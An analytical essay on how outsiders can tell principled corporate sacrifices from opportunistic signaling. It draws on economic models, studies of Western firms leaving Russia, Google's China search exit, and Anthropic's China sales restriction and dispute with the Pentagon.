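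Anthropic gave up sales by holding the model back. But everyone who read about the decision also learned that the company had built its most capable model yet, and this was about six months before it filed to sell shares. The gain in reputation may well have been worth more than the lost sales. The forgone profit may also have been smaller than it looks, since a release followed by a wave of break-ins could have driven away customers and brought lawsuits. An opportunistic company could have foreseen all this and made the same choice, so holding the model back may have been the right decision and still be weak evidence about the company's motives.

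### Estimating the cost and the return

Forgone profit can be far less than the revenue a company used to report. A company that left a collapsing market, as some did in Russia in 2022, may have had little left to lose there.

What a sacrifice shows about a company depends on what the company expected when it made the decision. Suppose a company withdraws a product, expecting to lose $100 million in profit and gain $60 million in goodwill. Then a film star praises the decision, and the goodwill turns out to be worth $300 million. The decision still shows that the company valued the conduct at $40 million or more, because that was its expected net loss. If a company instead expects to gain from the publicity but gets bad press and loses money, it has shown only poor judgment. We therefore can't infer from the eventual profit or loss whether a decision was sincere or just marketing.

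Outsiders seldom know V precisely, which weakens the inference even when they reason correctly. Suppose an outsider looking at the $100 million decision starts with even odds that the company is principled, and thinks there is a one in four chance that V was $60 million and a three in four chance that it was $150 million. A principled company would have acted either way, but an opportunist would have acted only if V was $150 million. After seeing the company act, the outsider should raise the probability that it is principled from 50% to only about 57%.

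Customers are only part of V. *Nothing but the Truth?* (de Bettignies, Liu and Robinson, 2020) points out that regulators who think well of a company are less likely to audit it, and activists are less likely to campaign against it. It also cites research by Kim and Yoon on investment managers who signed the United Nations' Principles for Responsible Investment. The signatories attracted more money, but their funds did not go on to earn better environmental and social ratings. *How does corporate altruism affect oligopolistic competition?* (Candel-Sánchez and Perote-Peña, 2024) describes a model by Hiller and Raffin in which selfish firms behave responsibly because this attracts productive workers who care about responsible behavior. For an AI company competing for a few hundred researchers, recruitment could be the largest part of the return.

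The audiences can also disagree. A company that refuses military work may please its engineers but anger the government, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon.

V can even be negative. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, observed that activists get angrier with a firm that claims virtue and falls short than with one that never claimed any. BP often talked about fighting global warming, and activists denounced it at the Johannesburg Earth Summit, while Exxon, a vocal climate sceptic, attracted less attention. Many social responsibility managers told another researcher that they did little or nothing to promote their work, and many worried that promoting it would look self-serving. If a company expects an act to cost it $20 million in goodwill and $100 million in profit, it has to value the conduct at $120 million or more to go ahead.

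The return also depends on how many other companies act. In Candel-Sánchez and Perote-Peña's model, a good deed adds little to a firm's reputation when most firms do the same. This limits imitation. Suppose half of all companies are principled, and customers would reward a company with $150 million if they were certain it was principled and nothing if they were certain it was not. If every company acts, customers see a 50% chance that each is principled and reward it with only $75 million. That is less than the $100 million cost, so opportunists drop out. But if they all drop out, only principled companies act, the reward rises back to $150 million, and opportunists return. The market settles when half the opportunists act, because two thirds of the companies acting are then principled. The reward is then $100 million, equal to the cost, so opportunists gain nothing by acting or abstaining.

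When the public becomes more enthusiastic about responsible companies, companies gain more by appearing responsible, so more of them pretend to be. In a model by Chen (2023), when managers can easily manipulate what they disclose, green investment can fall as green investors become keener, because more firms exaggerate and investors discount what they read. Firms whose business is doing badly are especially likely to exaggerate.

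### Four kinds of costly signal

A 2023 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, sorts costly signals in AI into four kinds. They differ in when the sender, such as a company, bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does next. The scheme comes from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which is about how countries make threats credible.

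| Kind | When the company pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Corporate example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It avoids the cost | An AI company publicly promises to test every model before release |
| Sunk costs | At once | None | A company builds a testing facility that it cannot resell |
| Instalment costs | Later, often bit by bit | None | A company signs up for years of outside checks on its systems |
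| Reducible costs | At once | It recovers some of the money | A company invests early in models whose workings people can interpret, and saves money later when it builds the transparent products it promised |

Real signals usually combine more than one kind of cost. In Quek's example, a country that builds a base abroad to show it will defend an ally sinks the cost of construction and then pays for upkeep in instalments. A company that builds a testing laboratory pays in the same two ways.

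When a company ties its hands by making a promise expensive to break, its motives become harder to judge. Suppose that breaking the promise would cost $80 million in fines and lost trust, and that keeping it costs $70 million. Even an opportunist will keep it. As the penalty grows, outsiders can rely more on the company's conduct but learn less from it about the company's values. They may still learn something from the company's willingness to be bound, since a company that means to keep its word has less to fear from the penalty.

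Companies can also weaken their own commitments, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Axios reported in 2026 that the company would no longer hold back a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had released a comparable or better one.

CSET's main corporate example of an instalment cost is also about Anthropic, which held back the first version of its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET considered this a credible sign of commitment to safety because Anthropic gave up possible revenue. Quek's analysis suggests some caution about such signals while they are still running, because the sender can stop incurring the cost. Anthropic could have ended the delay in any week, so each further week added to the evidence. CSET also said that the company aimed to promote industry norms, not to win a larger market share later, but the delay alone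 cannot establish that. A young company might have expected to benefit from waiting if it wanted to attract cautious researchers and friendly officials.

Quek also tested which costs people find convincing. In December 2017 he asked 1,707 American adults to imagine that one country had threatened another with war over a piece of territory. Each person read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale up to 10, and rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6. These were the average ratings:

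| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Of the four kinds of cost, only reducible costs were more convincing at a low level than no cost at all. Quek thinks that a half-hearted signal may make the sender look irresolute. The experiments involved imaginary wars, which are very different from corporate promises, and they measured what persuades people, which is not necessarily what separates honest senders from bluffers. An opportunist could use the same results to learn how to look sincere without sacrificing much.

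*Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki, 2026) compared the climate disclosure scores of 200 large European firms with their 2023 emissions. The gap between disclosure and performance was smaller for firms that used more renewable energy or invested more in environmental equipment. It was wider for firms that belonged to a flagship stock index or had endorsed a climate reporting framework. The estimate for the framework is rough because few firms had not endorsed it. With another agency's ratings, the effect of renewable energy remained but the effect of index membership vanished.

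That fits Spence's theory, but renewable energy directly lowers a firm's emissions, so part of the result is almost true by definition. A firm may also buy wind power because it is cheap. The study gives stronger evidence that expensive commitments are associated with better conduct than that they reveal a firm's values.

### When outsiders see only part of the conduct

The example so far involved a single act that outsiders could fully observe, but companies do many things and customers see only some of them. *Bad Greenwashing, Good Greenwashing* (Wu, Zhang and Xie, 2020) models this with two types of firm, one that values responsible conduct for its own sake and one that only wants profit. Customers pay more if they believe a firm is the responsible type, and they judge by the activities they can observe. In the model, the profit-seeking firm never spends anything on activities they can't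 see.

Suppose a responsible company would naturally spend $100 million on safety, spread evenly over many activities, and that any company gains $40 million from being thought responsible.

If outsiders can see 60% of the activities, an imitator would have to spend $60 million to earn $40 million, so it doesn't try. Both companies do what they would have done anyway, so outsiders can tell them apart.

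If outsiders can see 30% of the spending, imitation costs only $30 million and is worthwhile. The responsible company can prevent this by raising its visible spending to $40 million, which is more than it thinks it should spend on those activities.

If outsiders can see 5%, imitation costs $5 million. To distinguish itself, the responsible company would have to spend eight times as much as it wants to on a few visible activities, where most of the extra money would do little good. It tolerates the imitator instead, so outsiders cannot tell the two apart.

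If the reward for seeming responsible were $150 million, the opportunist would be willing to match the full $100 million even if observers could see everything, as in the top row of the earlier table. Wu and colleagues likewise find that a very large reward can make it impossible to distinguish principled companies from opportunists.

In the model, more transparency helps outsiders tell the companies apart, but it can also reduce the total amount of good conduct. While the opportunist is imitating the responsible company, it at least does the visible part of the work, and it stops when greater transparency makes imitation too expensive. The responsible company, meanwhile, may be overspending on visible work, and if its budget is fixed, the money comes out of work that nobody sees. An AI company with a fixed number of safety staff, for example, might move people from protecting its models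 against theft to publishing test scores.

A little more transparency can therefore be worse than a lot more, and regulators should think about which activities they bring into view. I don't think this is a case for secrecy, because at 60% visibility the responsible company no longer has any reason to overspend. Lavish visible effort is also ambiguous, because a responsible company may be trying to outspend its imitators.

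*Greenwashing Under Competition* adds advertising and competition to a model of the same kind. If advertising strongly influences customers, the profit-seeking firm imitates the responsible one. If its influence is moderate, the responsible firm overspends to prevent imitation, and if it is weak, the two firms behave differently without any overspending. When customers see little of what firms do, imitation persists under mild competition, but under fierce competition the responsible firm overspends to prevent it.

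Outsiders can also learn from a firm's silence. In the model by de Bettignies and colleagues, a firm first claims to be responsible or admits it is not. It may then obtain a hard measure of its performance, such as its carbon emissions, which it can publish or hide. A responsible firm publishes a good result, while an irresponsible one hides a bad result and says it has no data.

How suspicious that excuse looks depends on how many firms have data. Suppose half of all firms are responsible and every firm claims to be. If only 10% of firms can measure their emissions, a firm that discloses no data still has a 47% chance of being responsible. If 90% can, the chance drops to 9%. An irresponsible firm that expects such suspicion may do better to make no claim, because customers punish lying as well as bad conduct.

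De Bettignies and colleagues tested this on a 2013 British law that required companies to report their emissions if they could practically obtain the figures. More firms therefore had to try to measure their emissions, but they could still say they had failed. After the law, British firms' claims about their environmental efforts grew more slowly than those of similar firms in 15 other European countries. The difference was larger among firms that had not regularly disclosed their emissions before. This suggests that a missing test result should count more heavily against an AI company as the test becomes routine.

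### The patient opportunist

Spence noted that workers in his model look for jobs too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so the cost of a signal takes its place. Companies make promises year after year, so they can build such a reputation, and an opportunistic company has a reason to build one too.

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (David Kreps and Robert Wilson, 1982) and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, 1982) analyse a chain store that faces a new rival in one town after another. A price war in any one town costs the store more than sharing the market would. In the last town the store has no future rivals to deter, so it will share. Rivals can work that out, so fighting in the town before is pointless too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. But if rivals think there is even a small chance that the store always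 fights, an ordinary store will fight the early ones to be mistaken for a store that does, and will share the market only towards the end.

The same logic applies to promises, with a principled company in place of the store that always fights. An opportunist keeps its promises as long as being taken for a principled company is worth more than it could make by breaking them. Suppose this reputation brings in $20 million a year indefinitely, starting next year. It is worth $200 million today to an opportunist that discounts future income at 10% a year, but only $80 million to a less patient one that discounts it at 25%. A one-off gain of $100 million would therefore lead only the less patient company to break a promise.

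In the earlier test, patience raises V. Suppose a company has kept its promises for ten years, but breaking them would never have brought in more than $30 million. One would expect that record from a principled company and from either of these opportunists, so it is a poor guide to what the company will do when breaking a promise would bring in $500 million.

A good name is also worth less to a company with little future in which to use it, such as one close to bankruptcy. Success might put an AI company in the same position, if its leaders came to believe that one more model would give it a lead that no rival, customer or government could ever challenge. The gain from breaking a promise would then be largest just as the company's reputation stopped mattering. A modest amount of principle would not be enough to prevent this. A company that valued its promise at $50 million and its good name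 at $200 million would still break the promise for $500 million.

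## Reading market withdrawals

When a company leaves a country, outsiders can see roughly what it gave up, such as shops, factories or customers. That makes withdrawals one of the more promising places to look for principled behavior. They are also easy to misread, because companies often close foreign branches for ordinary business reasons.

An assessor can take a withdrawal in five steps:

1. Estimate the profit the company expected to make by staying, under the conditions it faced when it decided.
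2. List everything that was pushing it to leave, including laws, customers, staff, investors and the host government.
3. Find similar companies that faced the same choice and stayed.
4. Check that the company really left.
5. Watch whether it goes back, and on what terms.

An assessor can use the profit at stake and the pressures on the company to estimate whether an opportunist would also have left, and can check that estimate against the companies that stayed. Following up later keeps the assessor from giving credit for a withdrawal that the company never completed or later reversed.

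The largest body of evidence comes from Russia. After it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hundreds of Western companies said they would leave or cut back. Sanctions made business there harder but left most companies free to stay, so whether to leave was usually the company's own decision.

### What leaving Russia cost

Russia was a small market for most large Western companies. Pajuste and Toniolo started with the 1,090 companies in the S&P 500 and the STOXX Europe 600, share indices of large and mid-sized companies in the United States and Europe. They found Russian revenue figures for 718 of them, and Russia accounted for an average of 1.56% of these companies' revenue. A few companies depended on Russia much more. The packaging maker Mondi earned 16.7% of its revenue there, Carlsberg 9.8% and Renault 9.0%.

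Pajuste and Toniolo argue that the companies that left Russia first had little to lose. The 27 companies that had announced their departure by 1 March earned an average of 1.29% of their revenue in Russia, against 1.57% for the rest. The paper's abstract presents this difference as a finding, but it is not statistically significant. Even a significant difference would not establish what Pajuste and Toniolo call "woke-washing", the use of activist language as marketing, because principled companies also leave when leaving costs them little.

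The large losses companies reported when they left Russia are a poor measure of what leaving cost them. McDonald's took an accounting charge of $1.4 billion, but Hart, Thesmar and Zingales (2022), in *Private Sanctions*, point out that it would have taken part of that charge even if it had stayed, because business prospects in Russia had worsened. A write-down mostly records money a company spent years ago on restaurants or factories. By leaving, McDonald's gave up the profit its restaurants would still have earned, plus whatever it could have recovered by selling them later. The Russian government was reducing the profit from staying, for example by letting local firms use patents from "unfriendly" countries without paying. But it was also preparing a law to seize the assets of companies that left, which made leaving more expensive.

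Share prices offer another estimate of forgone profit minus reputational return, because they already reflect any goodwill that investors expect. In *How Can a Firm Suppress Shareholders’ Punitive Reaction to Its Disengagement*, Astvansh, Eshghi and colleagues studied 487 public companies that announced they were leaving or cutting back. In the seven days around the announcement, their shares did about 1.07% worse on average than market movements would predict, a loss of about $281 million for the average company. If investors were right, the average company withdrew at a net loss, which an opportunist would not have done.

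When a company's share price falls after it announces that it is leaving Russia, investors may partly be reacting to news that its Russian business was in worse trouble than they thought. The fall also has to be compared with the effect of staying, which investors could punish as well. Tosun, Eshraghi and Vigne (2024), in *Firms Entangled in Geopolitical Conflicts*, followed 269 US companies and found the worst returns, a loss of 3.1% within five days, among those that announced they would carry on as before. Clean exits also did badly at first, and half-measures such as suspending new investment did better. Over the following year, however, investors came to favour clean exits. Other studies have found that share prices rose after exit announcements, or barely moved. On this evidence, nobody can say with confidence that leaving Russia was a net sacrifice for the typical company.

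### Boycotts and the companies nobody noticed

Companies faced pressure from several sources at once to leave Russia. Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, named companies such as Nestlé and Unilever in speeches. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of Yale published a list grading companies from A, for a clean break, to F, for "digging in", and urged people to boycott those that stayed. Uniqlo's chief executive said its Russian shops would stay open because clothing was a necessity of life. Three days later, after a boycott campaign, the company closed them and blamed "operational challenges".

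To find out whether such cases were typical, Pajuste and Toniolo collected 20,316 tweets from the 60 days after the invasion that named a company in their sample, mentioned Russia or Ukraine, and used the word "boycott". They counted only tweets sent before the company announced its decision, to exclude reactions to it. They called a campaign viral if the company was in the top tenth for both the number of tweets and the number of followers those tweets could reach. Among the 665 companies with Twitter accounts, those facing a viral campaign were about 34 percentage points more likely to leave Russia, after controlling for size, industry, home region and Russian revenue. Russian revenue itself made no measurable difference.

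The campaigns were not aimed where the most money was:

| Company's market value | Average share of revenue from Russia | Companies that faced a viral campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Over $200 billion | 1.28% | 53% |
| $10 billion to $200 billion | 1.47% | 11% |
| $2 billion to $10 billion | 1.87% | 3% |

Mid-sized companies had the most business in Russia relative to their size, and hardly anyone campaigned against them. Five of the fifteen most exposed companies in the sample, all of them large, had left or suspended operations by 24 April. The four mid-sized companies among the fifteen had not, including Raiffeisen, an Austrian bank that earned 16.4% of its revenue in Russia. Four companies are too few to prove anything, but one would expect this pattern if many companies left because people were watching them.

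The link between campaigns and exits may be weaker than it looks. Most companies in the sample made no statement about Russia, and Pajuste and Toniolo counted those as staying. Many of them had little business there, so people had no reason to tweet about them. Companies known for their Russian business would attract campaigns and make announcements even if the campaigns didn't affect their decisions. Pajuste and Toniolo tried to address this by excluding silent companies that earned less than 0.2% of their revenue in Russia, and the result barely changed. But a company can earn 1% of its revenue in a country without the public associating it with that country.

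Companies had reason to expect customers to reward them for withdrawing. *Corporate Response to the War in Ukraine and Its Impact on Consumer Mindset*, a study summarised by the American Marketing Association, found that after companies withdrew or suspended operations, consumers heard better things about their brands and were more willing to consider and buy them. The improvement was larger for companies that already had a good reputation for social and environmental responsibility.

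Hart and colleagues asked 3,000 Americans to imagine being a customer, employee or shareholder of a company that refused to leave Russia. 66% said they would stop buying, quit or sell their shares if doing so cost them nothing. That fell to 53% at a personal cost of $100 and 43% at $500. Hart and colleagues estimate that cutting ties with such a company was worth about $250 to the average person. They multiply that by McDonald's 70 million daily customers and 2 million workers to get more than $18 billion, far above the $1.4 billion charge.

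The $18 billion is what leaving might have been worth to all those people if they felt as the Americans in the survey said they did. McDonald's would have lost far less than that by staying. People also tend to claim more willingness to boycott in surveys than they show in shops, and Pajuste and Toniolo cite research on other boycotts that found only limited effects on sales. A large consumer brand could still reasonably have expected a good deal of trouble in March 2022, far more than a maker of mining equipment could. The Stockholm School of Economics' *Navigating market exits* reports high rates of announced withdrawal in consumer-sensitive industries such as entertainment and tourism, while two thirds of energy companies and two thirds of metals and mining companies chose to stay.

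### Testing the motives against each other

Stäudle and Kunst (2026), in *Drivers of Corporate Social Responsibility*, tried to compare the possible motives directly. They studied 1,158 listed international companies that were active in Russia, using a Kyiv School of Economics dataset that sorts companies into those that had exited, were leaving, were waiting or were staying. They chose variables to represent four motives (financial, moral, legal, and political or reputational) and four theories of corporate governance. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each variable shifted the odds of a company being in each group.

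Two variables mattered most. Companies with more revenue in Russia were less likely to have fully exited, which supports the financial motive. Companies based in common-law countries, such as Britain and the United States, were also less likely to withdraw. The moral, legal and reputational motives were not among the main predictors.

These findings don't rule out a moral motive. Company databases don't record moral motives, so any study of this kind needs a stand-in, such as a rating or a past policy. If the stand-in is poor, a real moral motive will look like no motive. The finding that larger Russian revenue discouraged exit shows that companies responded to cost, but it doesn't separate principled companies from the rest. Revenue is a good measure of what a company had to lose, and even a principled company is less likely to leave a market when it has more to lose.

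The two studies measured different things, which may be why their findings on reputation seem to conflict. Pajuste and Toniolo looked at what companies announced in the first 60 days, while Stäudle and Kunst separated completed exits from stated intentions. Public pressure may have been enough to make companies announce something, with money then determining whether they followed through, but neither study tested this.

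Researchers have also examined whether companies with a good record before the war behaved better once it started. Adamska, Dąbrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Do companies walk the talk*, found that companies with stronger records of social responsibility were less likely to continue business as usual in Russia. *The role of ESG in the decision to stay or leave*, which used environmental, social and governance ratings, reports the same pattern. But in Adamska and colleagues' results, a good record was more strongly associated with symbolic steps, such as halting new investment, than with suspending operations or leaving.

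Adamska and colleagues infer that such companies had motives beyond protecting their reputations. They reason that the war threatened the companies' reputations less than a scandal of their own would, since the companies had not caused it. This is hard to reconcile with the consumer study, in which well-regarded companies gained the most from withdrawing. Those companies probably also had more to lose, so an opportunistic company with a good reputation would have behaved in much the same way. Opportunism explains the preference for symbolic steps at least as well.

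### Why pressure does not rule out principle

Pajuste and Toniolo conclude that many corporate leaders pursue social goals because they believe doing so will maximise returns. They may be right, but a correlation between boycotts and exits cannot establish this, because principled companies also respond to pressure.

In the earlier example of a $100 million sacrifice, neither company acted when the reputational return was $30 million, and only the principled one acted when it was $60 million. Suppose a boycott campaign raises the return on leaving Russia from $30 million to $60 million. A researcher who studied many such companies would find that boycotts strongly predicted exits, and every company that left would be principled.

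Campaigns can also work by telling a board something it may not have known or thought about, such as that its Russian subsidiary paid taxes towards the war. Campaigners also choose their targets, and if they concentrate on companies they think likely to give way, those companies will leave more often for reasons that have little to do with the campaign.

By Pajuste and Toniolo's definition, about 77 companies faced a viral campaign, while 144 companies in their slightly larger sample left or suspended operations, so many left without facing one. Some of these may have faced sanctions or complaints from their own staff, so an assessor has to list all the pressures on a company, not just viral campaigns. The most informative cases are companies that had a lot of business in Russia, sold little to the public, faced no serious legal obstacle to staying, and still left. Epiroc, a Swedish maker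 of mining equipment, earned 6.1% of its revenue there and suspended operations on 24 March. Its customers were unlikely to boycott it. Before giving it much credit, an assessor would need to know how many of its machines it could still legally and practically deliver.

Companies' stated reasons don't help much in judging their motives, since companies cited their stakeholders whether they left or stayed. BP's chief executive said that leaving was both right and in the shareholders' long-term interest. Astvansh and colleagues found that shareholders reacted better when an announcement focused on customers, suppliers and competitors, but not when it focused on employees and the community. A chief executive who left out of disgust at the war might well have hidden that motive and cited the supply chain instead.

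Some companies that stayed in Russia also cited principle. Koch Industries said that leaving would hand its factories to the Russian government and put its employees at greater risk. As with any other claim of principle, an assessor should ask what Koch gave up to act on it. The claim would be easier to believe if, for example, Koch had stopped investing in Russia and given its Russian profits to Ukrainian relief. PepsiCo said it had a responsibility to keep supplying essentials such as milk and baby food, but that doesn't explain why it also kept selling potato crisps.

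### Announced and completed exits

In early 2023, two groups of researchers published very different counts of corporate withdrawals from Russia. Sonnenfeld's team at Yale said that more than 1,000 companies had curtailed their operations there. Evenett and Pisani (2023), in *Less than Nine Percent of Western Firms Have Divested from Russia*, examined 1,404 companies from the European Union and the G7 countries with subsidiaries in Russia. Only 120 had completely disposed of at least one subsidiary by late November 2022, according to the Oman Observer's *Only 8.5% of Western firms have left Russia*.

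The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Two scientific groups clash over methodology behind exodus of Western companies* describes the dispute that followed. Both counts can be right, because Yale included companies that had suspended sales or scaled back, while Evenett and Pisani required proof that an owner had given up its stake. Their narrower definition misses a company that stopped exporting to Russia and owned nothing there. The Yale count includes companies that shut their shops but kept paying their staff, which kept open the option to return. Evenett and Pisani say that any figure from 5% to 13% is defensible, depending on how one reads the companies' public statements.

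The narrow count is more useful for judging principle, because suspending a business costs much less than giving it up. The companies that had left made up 8.5% of those counted but earned only 6.5% of the pre-tax profit. In an article for IPS Journal, Evenett and Pisani reported that leavers tended to be less profitable than companies that stayed, and that 15.8% of US companies had left, against 5.3% of German ones. The US figure is hard to reconcile with Stäudle and Kunst's result for common-law countries, and it's unclear which would hold if someone applied both methods to the same companies.

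A company may be keeping its promise to leave a market even if its exit is unfinished. Selling a business takes time even in peacetime, and the Russian government obstructed sales. A decree of October 2022 stopped 45 foreign banks from disposing of their Russian assets without Vladimir Putin's personal approval. An assessor should therefore look at what the company could control, such as whether it hired advisers, looked for buyers, and stopped advertising and investing. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs fail this sort of test. They were the first big US banks to announce that they were leaving, but they kept trading Russian companies' bonds until the US Treasury made clear that sanctions forbade buying them.

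How a company leaves also affects whether its sacrifice does any good. Renault took a heavy loss when it sold its Russian business to a state-backed body for one rouble, but the sale also left the Russian state with car factories. The *B4U Responsible Exit Report*, from B4Ukraine, a coalition that campaigns for companies to leave, concedes that there is still no widely accepted standard for a responsible exit. Critics who demand an immediate departure and then condemn the terms of sale ought to say what terms they would have accepted.

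The Financial Times' *Picking sides proves too hard for CEOs in a fragmenting world* noted that some companies, including Renault, sold their Russian businesses under contracts with buyback clauses. Such a clause reduces the sacrifice, because the company gives up its profits during the war but keeps a claim on later ones. A principled company might also want one if it objected to the invasion and not to Russia itself, so the timing of its return is better evidence of its motives. A company that left over the war can return without abandoning its principle once there is a settlement that Ukraine accepts. If it returns while the fighting continues but press attention has faded, it probably left because of the press coverage.

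### Google and Chinese search

Google opened a Chinese search site in January 2006 and agreed to leave out results the government forbade. It argued that people in China would be better off with a censored service than with none. On 12 January 2010 it announced that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and tried to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. It said it was no longer willing to censor its results, even if that meant closing the site. In March it began redirecting visitors to an uncensored site in Hong Kong, though it kept some research and sales staff on the mainland.

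On the principled reading, the attack on the activists convinced Google's leaders that their 2006 compromise had failed. Co-founder Sergey Brin had left the Soviet Union with his family as a child, and he spoke openly about not wanting to serve a similar system. On the commercial reading, Google was a distant second to the Chinese company Baidu, with about a third of the market, and the government kept obstructing its business. Analysts put its Chinese revenue at a few hundred million dollars a year, out of a total of nearly $24 billion. Google also sold email to businesses worldwide, and those customers would want a firm response to a break-in.

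The commercial reading explains why Google could afford to leave, but it is less good at explaining what Google did. A company worried only about theft would have moved its code and sensitive staff out of China and left the search site running, since ending censorship does nothing to keep hackers out. Google instead made the one demand that the Chinese government was sure to refuse. Google said the same attackers had targeted at least twenty other large companies, but hardly any of them left, and Microsoft kept running a censored Chinese version of Bing. Google also had a third of the search market in the country with the most internet users, which was hardly a failing business even if it earned little at the time.

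In August 2018, the news site The Intercept revealed that Google had been building Project Dragonfly, a censored search app for China. More than a thousand employees signed a letter of protest. In December, chief executive Sundar Pichai told Congress that Google had no plans to launch a search service in China. The following July, another executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended the project.

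Google's 2010 withdrawal could have been sincere, although critics took Dragonfly as proof that it had been for show. By 2017 China had about twice as many internet users as when Google left, so the company was forgoing far more revenue by staying out. Pichai had also taken over as chief executive, and Brin no longer had the same role in running the business. A company can sincerely turn down a few hundred million dollars and later be tempted by several billion. The two episodes suggest that Google put some, but limited, value on refusing to censor.

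Internal documents from before the attack would be the best evidence of Google's motives. If executives were already discussing how to leave a disappointing market in the autumn of 2009, the hacking gave them a respectable excuse. If they were planning to expand, Google gave up more than outsiders assumed. For Dragonfly, it would help to know whether managers cancelled it because they came to think it was wrong or because they feared losing engineers. If they feared losing engineers, the principle was the staff's, and Google would follow it only as long as it needed them.

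### Anthropic and its Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic already barred customers in China. On 4 September 2025, it announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that it would also refuse Chinese-controlled companies elsewhere. The rule covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a country where Anthropic does not sell. Anthropic explained that Chinese companies had been getting access through foreign subsidiaries, and that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services.

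Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, though RTÉ noted that OpenAI's products were also unavailable there. The ownership test was new, and it applied wherever the customer was. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the effect on revenue would be in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars".

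That figure refers to revenue and came from the company, which had an incentive to make it sound large. The forgone profit would be smaller, since Anthropic has to pay for the computing power that runs its models. If it was short of computing power and could sell the same capacity to someone else, it may have given up very little. But its revenue was then running at about $5 billion a year, so even $200 million was around 4% of it. That is a larger share than the average company in Pajuste and Toniolo's sample earned in Russia, and Anthropic's sales were growing fast.

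On the principled reading, Anthropic's leaders think powerful AI is dangerous in the hands of an authoritarian state, and they gave up business to keep Claude away from one. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that Dario Amodei had already publicly called for technological sanctions on China, so the company was at least being consistent.

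The commercial reading starts from the two worries in Anthropic's own announcement. The first was that Chinese companies would build things for their country's army and spies. The second was that they would use Claude to improve their own models through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and then compete with American companies. The Decoder relays that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected. All three develop AI models, and refusing to supply competitors is ordinary business sense.

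The withdrawal can also be read politically. Anthropic asked for strong export controls in the same announcement, and a company that has given up its own Chinese customers makes that request more convincingly. Amodei brought up the lost revenue again in 2026, during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. But September 2025 was an odd time to withdraw if the aim was to please the White House, because the administration had agreed that summer to let Nvidia resume selling some of its AI chips to China, and Anthropic was pressing for the opposite.

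The breadth of the rule is some evidence for the security motive. Anthropic refused every company with majority Chinese ownership, including any that just wanted help with bookkeeping, when refusing only companies that train AI models would have been enough to hold back competitors. However, a blanket rule is also easier to enforce, since a company that wants to distil a model can get a harmless-looking affiliate to open the account.

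A better test is how Anthropic treats other authoritarian governments when there is money to gain and no competitor to hold back. In the same week as the new restriction, it announced a funding round that included the Qatar Investment Authority, a state fund. The two decisions don't contradict each other, because taking a government's money is different from giving it access to a model, and a minority investor cannot order Anthropic to hand anything over. But they do suggest that the principle is narrower than a refusal to deal with authoritarian states. Selling Claude to the security services of a friendly autocracy would make it hard to maintain that the risk of authoritarian misuse had driven the China rule, while turning down such a contract without telling anyone would make the case for principle much stronger.

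## Reading refused contracts and forbidden uses

A company can keep a customer and still forbid certain uses of what it sells. An AI company can ban a dozen uses in its terms of service for years without losing a sale, as long as no customer wants those uses. Outsiders learn more about the company's commitment when a customer with money to spend asks it to drop a ban.

The Pentagon asked Anthropic to do this in late 2025. The dispute went to court, so outsiders can read about emails and meetings that would normally stay private and check what Anthropic knew when it refused.

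### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the terms. Military users faced fewer restrictions than ordinary customers and could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. Two bans applied throughout, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

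In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Dario Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, and cut it off from other agencies and from companies that work with the Pentagon. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

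Amodei refused on 26 February and gave a different reason for each ban in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He said mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, and that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he considered today's models too unreliable. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable.

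A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

### What Anthropic could expect when it refused

The contract was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. It could bring in at most $200 million over two years, and only part of that would have been profit. Before the deadline, O'Brien (2026) wrote in *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic* that the company could afford to lose a defence contract.

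The designation was a much bigger threat. Anthropic later told the court that, if the measures stood in full, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". *Pentagon assault on Anthropic sends shockwaves across Silicon Valley*, a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, noted that Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia had invested billions in Anthropic and also supplied the military, so Hegseth's order put those partnerships at risk too.

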